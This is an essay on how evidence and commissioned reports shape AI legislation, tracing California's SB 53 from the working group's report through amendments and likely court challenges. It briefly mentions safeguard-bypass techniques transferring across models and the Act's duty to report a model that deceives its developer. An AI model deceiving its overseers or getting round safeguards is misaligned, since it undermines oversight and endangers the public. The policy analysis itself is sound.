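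Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of declaring an effect that isn't real, but the trial by Hong and colleagues had a more than 50% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success. That balance may be acceptable to a scientist who wants to avoid publishing false discoveries, but an official trying to prevent a biological attack probably should not accept it.

The link between errors and evidence can be written as a formula. Suppose a law is needed only if some claim is true, and the claim has probability p. Passing the law when the claim is false does harm F, and failing to pass it when the claim is true does harm M. The expected harm of acting is (1 − p)F and the expected harm of not acting is pM, so the legislature should act if

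p > F / (F + M)

If passing a needless law is as bad as failing to pass a needed one, the legislature should act once the claim behind the law is more likely true than false. If failing to pass a needed law would be nine times as bad, a probability above 10% is enough. If passing a needless law would be nine times as bad, the probability has to be above 90%. How legislators weigh a lost business against a lost life should affect how much evidence they ask for, but not how strong they think the evidence is.

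### A break-even calculation

The same reasoning works for a rule that would only partly prevent a loss. Suppose a rule costs C a year. Without it, there is a chance p each year of a loss L, and the rule cuts that chance by a fraction r. The rule saves rpL a year on average, so it pays for itself if

p > C / (rL)

Suppose, for illustration, that the rule costs $20 million a year and the loss is $1 billion, the amount of property damage at which SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic. If the rule cuts the chance of the loss by 10%, it breaks even when the chance without the rule is 20% a year. If it cuts the chance by half, it breaks even at 4%. If it cuts the chance by less than 2%, it cannot pay for itself even when the loss would otherwise be certain.

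Most of the dispute over AI legislation concerns p and L, which describe the danger. But a legislator who is certain that the chance of the loss is 10% a year may still not know whether to pass this rule, because at that chance the rule is worth passing only if r is above 20%. A report that describes the hazard in detail but gives no evidence about r is therefore not enough to decide whether to pass it.

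Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world remains limited, partly because few people report or monitor incidents. The UN panel found dozens of governance instruments in use worldwide, but says they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". A study showing that a particular safeguard halves successful misuse could therefore strengthen the case for a bill more than another study showing that misuse is possible.

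### What information is worth

The main benefit of a reporting rule is that it may help the government make a better decision later. The break-even formula can make such a rule look worthless because it may prevent few disasters directly. Suppose a reporting rule costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of improving a later decision by $200 million. The expected value of the information is $20 million, four times the rule's cost. The rule would break even if that chance were only 2.5%.

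Suppose, in the example of the $20 million rule, that the $1 billion loss has a 10% chance of happening each year. The rule is equally likely to cut that chance by 10% or by 50%, and nobody knows which. If it is 10%, the rule saves $10 million a year, which is $10 million less than it costs. If it is 50%, the rule saves $50 million a year, which is $30 million more than it costs. A legislature that adopts the rule without knowing can expect to gain an average of $10 million a year. A legislature that found out first would adopt the rule only if the cut were 50%, and could expect to gain an average of $15 million a year. Finding out is therefore worth $5 million a year.

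But finding out would be useless if the legislature would adopt the rule whatever it learned. This is a danger for laws meant to produce evidence, because a government can collect reports for years without changing anything. One remedy is to decide in advance what evidence will lead to what response. Some AI companies already make such "if-then" commitments, promising particular safeguards if their models reach particular capabilities. A legislature could do the same, which would let members who disagree about the danger agree on what evidence would change their minds.

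### What the formula leaves out

The break-even formula needs a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply a reliable one. Their objection is much weaker against a break-even point than against a forecast, because a legislator who doesn't know whether the chance of a loss is 6% or 9% can still see that both are above a break-even point of 4%. But if informed people's estimates run from 0.1% to 30%, they fall on both sides of that point, and the formula can't settle whether to legislate.

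Catastrophes also vary in size. Suppose that 99% of them would cost $1 billion and 1% would cost $1 trillion. The average loss is then about $11 billion, and the break-even chance for a rule that cuts the risk by 10% falls from 20% to about 1.8%. Nearly all of that change comes from the rare extreme case, for which there is the least evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor used the example of aliens because anyone can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster.

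The cost C is also hard to estimate. It should include useful products that companies delay or never build because of the rule, which nobody can observe directly. A rule might even increase the danger, for example by driving users to developers it does not cover, which would make r negative. Any estimate of a new rule's benefit should also count only the harm that existing laws would not have prevented.

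The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. AI companies and their customers would pay most of the $20 million, while the people hurt in a disaster might never have used the product. Some legislators will think it fair to make a company spend more than a dollar to prevent its product from doing a dollar's worth of harm to strangers.

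## How a report's recommendations are turned into a bill

Legislators vote on the wording of a bill, not on the report behind it. Even when a report makes a good case for a rule, the bill may contain a weaker, stronger or different rule. Checking whether the two match requires tracing each provision back to its source.

SB 53 is a good bill to practise on because its drafting left a detailed public record. A reader can compare four texts: the California Report of June 2025; the bill with the amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in July and Senator Wiener accepted; the 5 September version; and the Act, including its opening findings, which is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

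### Tracing one number

Under the Act, a developer has the full set of duties only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The California Report mentions revenue tests as one way to spare startups but suggests no amount, so it supports at most the type of test.

The July version set the threshold at $100 million. Committee staff explained that Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, had recently used that figure in its own proposal. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, and the committee's analysis that month lists the increase among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This history does not make $500 million a bad choice, but a legislator cannot defend it by citing the working group.

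Tracing any other provision takes the same steps. A researcher writes down exactly what the provision requires and of whom, then checks whether the report recommended that, offered it as an option or only described it. The researcher then finds the version of the bill in which the wording changed and looks for the reason somebody gave at the time. Matching words do not prove that a provision came from the report, because drafters could have taken some ideas, such as audits, from SB 1047.

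Legislators sometimes change a bill without a published explanation. Staff spent about five pages explaining the July amendments but did not mention the one that lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 to 50.

### Six subjects in four texts

The Act kept the September provisions on all six subjects below, so the last column gives the Legislature's findings on each one.

| Subject | California Report | July version | September version | Findings in the Act |
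|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies should be more open about data, safety, security, testing and effects on society | Publish a detailed safety protocol, and risk assessment results for each release | Publish a safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each release | Some developers' voluntary reporting is inconsistent or insufficient |
| Third-party assessment | Independent evaluation of risks, with legal protection for researchers | Yearly audits from 2030; details of outside testers' access and independence | No audits; state how far outside evaluators took part | Nothing |
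| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report to the Attorney General within 15 days; the public may report too | The same deadline, but to the Office of Emergency Services, and fewer incidents count | Timely reporting is essential |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Protections are a key instrument of transparency |
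| Scope | Do not use computation alone; avoid generic company-size tests; exemptions for startups may be appropriate | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations for basic duties; over $500 million in revenue as well for full duties | The law should avoid burdening smaller companies |
| Updating | Be able to change both the numbers and what they measure | The Attorney General may redefine who is covered | The Department of Technology advises the Legislature each year | More legislation may be needed |

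In July, staff usually quoted the report when they explained an amendment. In September, they cited the opposition's concerns as the general reason for the changes. But at least one of those concerns brought the bill closer to the report's advice. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill neglected marginal risk, which Bommasani and colleagues had told policymakers to concentrate on. The September version excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Because earlier foundation models don't count as such a source, the standard does not loosen with each new release.

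### Why the audits came and went

In July, committee staff noticed that the bill did not require independent audits, although Bommasani and colleagues had called third-party risk assessment essential. Staff quoted the report at length and proposed yearly audits, starting in 2030 because people who commented on the draft report had warned that the auditing industry was immature. Wiener agreed to the requirement that month, but the September amendments removed it.

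The audits in the July bill only loosely matched what Bommasani and colleagues had recommended, so it would be too simple to say that the bill followed the report in July and abandoned it in September. An auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough for anyone to tell, but nobody would have had to test the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues mainly want outsiders to look for risks in models, and they value those with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Under the July bill, each developer would have hired its own auditor, and Bommasani and colleagues call evaluators who work under contract "second-party".

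A smaller cut in September is harder to explain. Bommasani and colleagues write that the public needs to know how much time and access outside testers had before a model's release, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what they could disclose. The July bill required almost exactly this information. The Act requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so a developer could comply without mentioning that its testers had only two days with the model. Developers could have published the missing details in a few sentences without the help of an auditing industry, so that industry's immaturity does not justify dropping the requirement.

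Anthropic supported the September version. In a letter the committee reprinted, the company noted that the working group had endorsed a "trust but verify" approach and wrote that SB 53 implements it through disclosure requirements. Bommasani and colleagues wanted whistleblowers and independent researchers to do some of the verifying. The Act protects some whistleblowers but gives independent researchers no new protection.

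### Who the law covers

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training computation alone to decide whom a law covers. Computation is a poor guide to risk, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the amount a model needs. They think it may work best as an easy first filter, to find developers who deserve a closer look. They also advise against generic tests of company size, because a small company, such as China's DeepSeek, can build an influential and possibly dangerous model.

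But they also say that an exemption based on headcount or revenue may be appropriate if a rule is meant to encourage startups. If the rule is meant to prevent misuse, they suggest considering models' scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

Each side of the debate over the bill could quote the report accurately and still give a partial account of it. The committee quoted the advice against relying on computation and responded by adding a revenue test, a kind of test the report warns against in the same chapter. In September, the trade groups opposing the bill quoted the warning about company size but not the passage about startups.

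The Act requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its languages and intended uses. A developer that also has more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

Three hypothetical developers with equally capable models would have different duties under the Act. A startup with $40 million in revenue that trains its model with 2 × 10^26 operations has the basic duties but does not have to publish a risk assessment. A company with $600 million in revenue that uses the same amount of computation has all the duties. Another company with $600 million in revenue has better algorithms and needs only 9 × 10^25 operations. If it has never trained a larger model, it has no duties under the Act, although its model may be just as dangerous as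 the others.

The revenue test spares small companies, as Bommasani and colleagues say such a test can, but it does not help to find dangerous models. Computation is still the only test for the basic duties, and the Act's second filter measures a developer's income when, by the report's reasoning, it should examine risk more closely. The Legislature had a practical excuse, since Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but concede that it is unclear which evaluations are trustworthy enough.

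The tiers differ in enforcement as well as in duties, because the Act's civil penalties apply only to developers above the revenue line. The startup must report a critical incident, but the Attorney General cannot seek a civil penalty under the Act if it fails to.

### Who can change the definitions

A threshold written in 2025 may soon cover the wrong developers. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to be able to change the numbers and, if necessary, to measure something else. They suggest three considerations for choosing a measure:

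- **Determination time** is when a developer can first know that the law covers it. A developer can estimate computation before training, but it learns how many people use a model only after release.
- **Measurability** is how hard the quantity is to measure and how far people agree on the method.
- **External verifiability** is whether anyone besides the developer can check the answer.

The July bill let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. The Attorney General had to consider whether developers could know before training that the law would cover them, how complex it was to determine whether they were covered, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These are close to the report's three considerations, and "external verifiability" appears in both texts. This overlap is some of the best evidence that drafters used the report for its content as well as its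 prestige.

The Act keeps the same criteria, but they now guide the Department of Technology when it advises the Legislature on whether to change the definitions. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The Attorney General could have issued a regulation to change who was covered, but the Legislature must pass a bill to act on the department's advice. SB 53 took almost a year from introduction to taking effect, so on the same timetable, a bill introduced in response to the first recommendations would take effect around the start of 2028.

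The trade groups reasonably objected to the earlier plan in July, arguing that major policy decisions belong to the Legislature and that the Attorney General lacked expertise in the subject. The report cannot settle how much power elected legislators should hand to an official, because that is partly a question about democracy. Relying on advice is slower than the earlier plan, but it also has one advantage. The Attorney General could not have extended the law to poorly funded developers without new legislation, whereas the department can recommend new definitions for both tiers.

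### Incidents and whistleblowers

The plan for incident reports follows the report closely. It requires developers to report incidents and allows members of the public to do so, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. They also advise starting with a narrow definition of an incident.

The September amendments made the definition much narrower. The July version would have required developers to report any theft of a model's trained parameters. Under the Act, a theft counts only if it results in death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, so developers do not have to tell the state about a stolen frontier model if nobody has yet been harmed.

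The amendments also removed a duty that would have helped answer Newsom's original question about how fast AI is advancing. The July version would have required developers to report the first time one of their models crossed a threshold they had set for dangerous capabilities. Over several years, those reports would have given the state a record of when each company's models reached each threshold. Developers above the revenue cutoff still have to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, so some of that record will exist. They also have to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but those summaries are confidential.

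With the report's broader purpose in mind, Bommasani and colleagues compared incident reporting with systems in other fields that collect near misses as well as accidents. A narrow definition is consistent with their advice, but one that leaves out most near misses will produce much less of the evidence they wanted. The main exception is that developers have to report a model that deceives them in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt.

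Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company can ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law, which may leave a whistleblower who reports it unprotected. The Act closes much of this gap by requiring large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so employees can now report a breach of the framework as a violation of the Act.

However, the Act protects fewer people than the July version did when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The July version covered employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. The Act's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. According to the committee's September analysis, outside testers and auditors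 have no protection under the bill, although they may be the first people outside a company to see a dangerous result.

### Penalties

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million in July to $1 million in the Act. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is a drop from 2% of revenue to 0.2%.

The $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. An unintentional violation that endangered nobody carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a company had 30 days to correct its first such violation. The Act replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, which lowered the limit for the worst conduct and raised it for minor mistakes. It also required the penalty to depend on severity. The trade groups complained that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine, which had not been possible in July.

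Bommasani and colleagues don't suggest amounts for fines, so their report supports neither the old maximum nor the new one. To defend either, a legislator would need evidence about what size of fine changes how companies this large behave.

### Recommendations the Act leaves out

The Act requires no outside assessment and also omits the legal safe harbour that Bommasani and colleagues want for independent researchers. Many companies' terms of service forbid some kinds of safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw can lose access to the model or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. The July version had no safe harbour either, so the omission was not one of the September concessions.

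The Act also doesn't create a way to share information about a flaw with everyone it affects. Bommasani and colleagues note that a technique for getting around one model's safeguards often works on models from other companies. They want a system that would alert those companies and the businesses that have built products on the models. The Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with other public bodies, but this arrangement is much narrower.

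The Act also requires no disclosure about how developers acquire their data or how their models affect society after release. A separate California law already requires developers to publish information about their data, so that omission makes some sense. Omitting effects on society is harder to reconcile with the report, which identifies this as an area where developers disclose especially little.

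The Act provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but the report does not recommend one. Bommasani and colleagues mention public funding for AI research only as one of the commenters' topics that they considered out of scope. CalCompute may be a good idea, but the argument for it has to come from other sources.

### Errors in passing the evidence on

Like Wiener's statement, the July findings on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control left out the word "unclear", so the California Report's "unclear but growing" evidence became "growing evidence". A careful reader could have noticed, because the bill's sponsors quoted the full phrase in a letter that the committee printed in the same document.

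The newer evidence that Bommasani and colleagues added to their final version gave some support to the word "growing", but a growing body of evidence can still be weak.

The Legislature then adopted a weaker finding than the report would have supported. The Act states only that "there is concern" about these risks, which is true but makes no claim about the evidence.

Another change to the findings removed some of the report's best evidence. The July version of the bill included findings that transparency was valuable "given current information deficits" and that companies can know much more than the public about the effects of their technology. The Act omits the quoted phrase and replaces the second claim with a statement that access to information would benefit public trust. The Act does include a later finding that some developers report too little, but the Legislature could have described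 the secrecy of AI companies more directly, since it was among the best-supported facts in the report.

Other errors came from people who misread or did not update the bill:

- **The unit of computation.** Committee staff described the July threshold as 10^26 operations per second, and in September they made the same mistake about SB 1047. Both bills count total operations. A machine that performs 10^18 operations per second would have to be 100 million times faster to reach that rate, so a law written the way staff described it would have covered nobody.
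- **An old statement.** Before senators took their final vote, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses gave them a summary that reprinted Wiener's earlier statement. According to that statement, the Attorney General would receive incident reports and could adjust the bill's scope, "as recommended by the Report". The September amendments had removed both powers. Elsewhere, the same summary describes the new arrangements correctly.
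- **An old cost estimate.** The Senate summary also gives the Department of Justice's estimate of about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The work it describes includes reviewing incident reports, which the September version gave to the Office of Emergency Services.
- **A threshold from another bill.** The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected in July to a $100 million threshold for the cost of computation. SB 1047 had such a threshold, but the version of SB 53 then before the committee did not.

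Even the vote count can mislead. Both Assembly analyses list the Senate's 37–0 vote at the top of the first page, but senators cast those votes in May, on the much smaller bill that existed before the final report.

None of these mistakes changed what the law requires, because courts and companies follow the bill's text, but the mistakes could have misled legislators about what they were voting for. Checking the summary against the bill's current text takes a few minutes and would have caught most of them.

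### How officials use research

Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how governments use research, described seven meanings of "using" research in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). In the problem-solving model, officials get knowledge they lack for a decision from research. The criteria for updating SB 53's definitions fit this model well, since drafters took a technical list from the report and applied it to the problem it was meant to address.

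In Weiss's political model, people have already taken a position and use research to argue for it. Anthropic, SB 53's sponsors and the trade groups opposing the bill all used the California Report this way. Weiss thought this was acceptable as long as nobody distorts the findings, and that it worked best when all sides have access to the research. All sides had the California Report, but dropping the word "unclear" was a small distortion.

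Officials can also use research before it has produced any findings. An agency under pressure can point to a study in progress as a reason to delay, which Weiss calls tactical use. A governor who has just vetoed a popular bill might commission a report partly for this purpose. Newsom later signed SB 53, which suggests that delay was not his only aim, though it cannot show what he intended at the time.

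Weiss thought research perhaps most often influences policy through what she called enlightenment, the gradual spread of ideas that change how people think about a problem. Comparing drafts is a poor way to detect this influence, because an idea can shape a bill that uses none of its original wording. For example, a legislator might read the California Report, come to see disclosure as a way of producing evidence, and write a provision that resembles nothing in the report.

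In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of immigration policy in Europe, the political scientist Christina Boswell wrote that officials may cite research either to support a particular policy or to legitimise their organisation by showing that it has the knowledge to make sound decisions. When they want legitimacy, having consulted experts can matter more than what the experts concluded.

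The findings of SB 53 look partly like legitimation. The Legislature declared the working group's principles "sound" in July and kept the declaration after removing the audits from the bill. But legitimation doesn't explain the borrowed criteria or the two-part system of incident reports well, since few members of the public would notice either. The pattern could also be the result of ordinary compromise, in which drafters took the report seriously and then gave up the parts that would have lost them too many votes.

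A drafting history cannot show what legislators would have done without the report. Experiments come closer to showing this for other officials. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued larger studies more but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, which is worrying if a policy's success depends on local conditions, as Cartwright argues it often does.

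In another experiment, Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the probability that a municipality would send such letters by only 10 percentage points, even though the policy was simple, cheap and backed by good evidence.

Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos found another obstacle in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024). They followed up 73 randomised trials that US city departments had run on residents to improve city letters, emails and other messages, and observed what the departments did with the results. Departments later used a tested message in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. The biggest factor was whether the city had already been sending some version of the message. Departments adopted changes to existing messages about 67% of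 the time, but new messages only about 12%.

The pattern was similar for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so the researchers attribute it mainly to organisational inertia. Existing messages go out every year, but someone has to remember to start a new one.

State legislators writing a contested law face organised lobbying, unlike city staff revising a letter, and they had no trials of AI audits to consult. Still, SB 53 shows a similar pattern. Several major companies already published safety frameworks and system cards, and the Act lets a developer meet its transparency reporting duty with a system card. Legislators dropped compulsory audits, which would have needed a new industry. One bill cannot show whether inertia or lobbying was the main cause. But if legislators behave at all like the city departments, better evidence for audits might not have been enough to keep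 them in the bill.

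## Whether a report helps a law survive in court

A company that fails to persuade the Legislature can sue and repeat its argument in court. In the United States, how much evidence the state needs to defend the law depends mostly on which right the company says it violates, so a report that is unnecessary in one lawsuit can be far too weak in another. There is no known ruling on whether SB 53 is constitutional, so any view of its chances is an inference from other cases.

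### How much evidence courts ask for

Courts apply the most lenient standard, rational-basis review, to most economic regulation. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), satellite television companies challenged a federal rule that required some of them to get a local franchise and exempted others, depending on who owned the buildings they served. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, holding that a legislature's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data" and that the challengers had to rule out every conceivable reason for the rule, including reasons Congress had never considered.

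California would hardly need a report under this standard. Suppose a developer with $600 million in revenue challenged SB 53 for giving it more duties than a rival with $400 million. The working group never suggested the Act's $500 million threshold, but the state's lawyers could defend it just by pointing out that bigger companies can more easily afford the paperwork.

Intermediate scrutiny requires real evidence. In the two *Turner Broadcasting* cases, cable companies challenged a federal requirement to carry local broadcast channels, which Congress thought would otherwise lose their audiences and close. In 1994 the Supreme Court sent the case back for more evidence. The lead opinion said the government had to show that the harm was real and that the requirement would relieve it. It also said courts should defer to Congress's predictions if they were "reasonable inferences based on substantial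 evidence". After 18 months of further fact-finding, the Court upheld the requirement 5–4 in 1997. The majority asked whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable, not whether it was correct.

A commissioned report can help most at this level, because a legislature can reasonably draw inferences from a competent synthesis. But the report has to cover the remedy as well as the harm, and the California Report has much less evidence on the remedy. The 1997 decision also relied partly on material gathered after Congress had acted. If a court did the same with SB 53, the state could add the 2025 transparency index, and a challenger could add the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage.

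Strict scrutiny is much harder to satisfy. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California cited studies linking violent video games to aggression to defend its ban on selling them to children. The state argued that it needed no stronger evidence under *Turner*. The Supreme Court held that *Turner* did not apply to a law that singled out speech for its content, and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Nearly all the research showed only correlation, not causation. A researcher whose work the state relied on had also conceded that Bugs Bunny cartoons had similar effects, yet the law did not restrict cartoons. The state had not shown what effect the games had beyond that of what children already watched, a problem similar to the marginal-risk objection in AI policy.

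Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that he and most other judges lacked the expertise to settle the science. He gave weight to the associations of health professionals that had reviewed the studies and found a significant risk. He treated expert endorsement as evidence, much as a legislator does when relying on a commissioned report, while the majority examined the studies themselves and found them too weak.

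### Disclosure as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, which includes requiring a company to publish information. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that mandatory disclosure may face a challenge on these grounds. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain that a law dictating what someone must say usually gets strict scrutiny, unless the speech is commercial. Advertising is the standard example of commercial speech, but courts disagree about what else counts.

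Judges apply two easier tests to commercial speech. The more lenient comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could make him add that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. The other test, a form of intermediate scrutiny from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires the rule to advance a substantial interest directly and go no further than necessary.

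Even *Zauderer* requires some evidence. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered two notices that California required from pregnancy centres, most of which opposed abortion. Licensed centres had to tell clients about state-funded services that included abortion, and the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is a controversial topic. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court found that this notice would fail even under *Zauderer*, partly because the state had not shown that women didn't already know the centres were unlicensed. A report can supply this kind of evidence by documenting what the public doesn't know, and the California Report does so fairly well about AI developers.

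In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content. The judges suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing policies. But this law made companies address categories the state had chosen, such as hate speech and misinformation, so the court applied strict scrutiny.

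Scientific disagreement can also make a disclosure controversial. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the danger. A company challenging an AI law could therefore use a report's honest account of disagreement as evidence. For example, it could quote Bommasani and colleagues, who write that experts disagree on how likely AI's severe harms are. Such a quotation would be most damaging to a law that made developers print the state's own warning. It should matter less for SB 53, which makes them describe their own tests and precautions.

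### The lawsuit over training data

The main test of these rules for AI is a suit over another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as who owns the data and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

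The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order at length. Bernal found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Citing common sense rather than a study, he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries.

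California may need more than that later, because the state eventually has to justify the law under *Central Hudson*. To get the law suspended, xAI had to show that it would probably win, and Bernal complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he also wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, since further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use for important decisions or that the law demands too much. A study of how customers use such summaries would help California more than reports on catastrophic risk would.

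The two sides also disagreed about whose words count as evidence of the law's purpose. To show that the law targeted particular viewpoints, xAI quoted a phrase about biased data from a legislative analysis. Bernal noted that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, not from a legislator or the law itself. The California Report has a stronger connection to SB 53, because the Legislature names it in the Act. Even so, a company would struggle to show that legislators adopted every sentence in the report, especially since they left out some of its main recommendations.

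The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Outside experts have tried to add to the evidence through amicus briefs, which people who are not parties to a case can submit. One group of AI researchers told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). That claim bears directly on whether the law is useful. Another brief, which Transformer describes, cites its own almost 30 signatories as evidence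 of public pressure to regulate AI. This argument is weaker because public pressure does not show that disclosure works.

### What a climate ruling suggests about SB 53

The same appeals court decided a closer parallel on 9 November 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued to block two California climate disclosure laws, as Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, reported. The decision was preliminary, like Bernal's, and the court treated different duties very differently:

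| What companies had to disclose | Standard | Result for now |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Intermediate scrutiny | Allowed |
| Other emissions up and down their supply chains | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Financial risks from climate change | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |

According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), California argued that requiring companies to report emissions would prevent misleading green advertising, but the court found no proof that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled people. The requirement survived because it served other interests, such as informing investors. California would have a similar problem if it defended SB 53 as a way to prevent deception by AI companies, because the California Report's tobacco and oil cases are not evidence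 that AI developers routinely mislead the public.

The state had submitted no relevant evidence that reporting supply-chain emissions would reduce them. The court also thought voluntary reporting, or estimates by the state, would be less burdensome. It objected to the financial risk reports because they required companies to predict uncertain events, such as future laws and lawsuits, and to make value judgements on a politically contested subject.

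Nobody knows yet whether judges will apply this reasoning to SB 53. If they do, the requirement to disclose basic facts about each model, such as its release date and languages, looks fairly safe. So does incident reporting, which mostly concerns past events and goes confidentially to the state. PPC Land notes that Bernal distinguished reporting to the government from disclosure to the public, which usually gets strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit.

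The requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because a company has to judge how likely its model is to contribute to a disaster as the Act defines it. The state could answer that developers set their own thresholds and report the results of tests on their own products. It could also argue that the summaries help customers choose a model, but most people probably don't consider the risk of a biological attack when they choose a chatbot.

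If strict scrutiny did apply, California would have little trouble showing that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It would have more trouble showing that voluntary disclosure is not enough. The Legislature concedes in the Act's findings, available in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The transparency index supports its finding that some developers report too little, so the California Report would be useful in court on that point. But no study in the report shows that publishing risk assessments makes a catastrophe less likely, and after *Brown* a judge might not accept an educated guess that it does.

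Courts have sometimes accepted less conclusive evidence when the danger is catastrophic. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful methods. It applied a demanding standard but held that the government did not need conclusive proof when trying to prevent imminent harm in foreign affairs and national security. California could cite this case when arguing about the risk of biological weapons, but it might not get the same deference, because the Court was relying on the expertise of Congress and the president in foreign affairs and national security.

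### Other challenges to state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, though no federal suit against SB 53 is known. The order names two possible grounds. One is that federal law overrides the state law. Judges would decide that mainly by comparing the two laws, so a report on AI risk would hardly help. The other is that the state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Judges might then weigh the burden against the law's local benefits, and they could use evidence about what disclosure costs developers and what it achieves.

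xAI has also sued over Colorado's AI Act, on 9 April 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. That Act is a looser parallel to SB 53, because it makes developers and users of AI systems take care to prevent discrimination in automated decisions.

### Findings, reports and trial evidence

A legislature can write almost anything into a bill's findings without facing cross-examination. Judges give findings some weight but can check them. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion but refused to rely on some of Congress's findings. Congress had found that no medical school taught the method, but testimony at trial showed that some did. A company challenging SB 53 could likewise call witnesses to dispute the Legislature's findings about developers' reporting.

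The state can use the report behind a finding in two ways at trial. If the state offers it only to show what legislators had read when they voted, the judge uses it to decide whether they had a reasonable basis for the law, as in *Turner*, and the report doesn't have to be true. If the state offers it to prove that its claims about AI are true, the report is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom. Judges generally exclude hearsay at trial because the other side can't question the person who made the statement.

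In civil cases, an exception to the rule against hearsay lets federal courts admit a public office's factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the other side shows that the report is untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the spouses of two pilots killed in a Navy training crash blamed the aircraft, while the manufacturer relied on a Navy investigator's opinion that pilot error was the most probable cause. The Supreme Court held that the exception also covers opinions and conclusions that are based on a factual investigation and are trustworthy.

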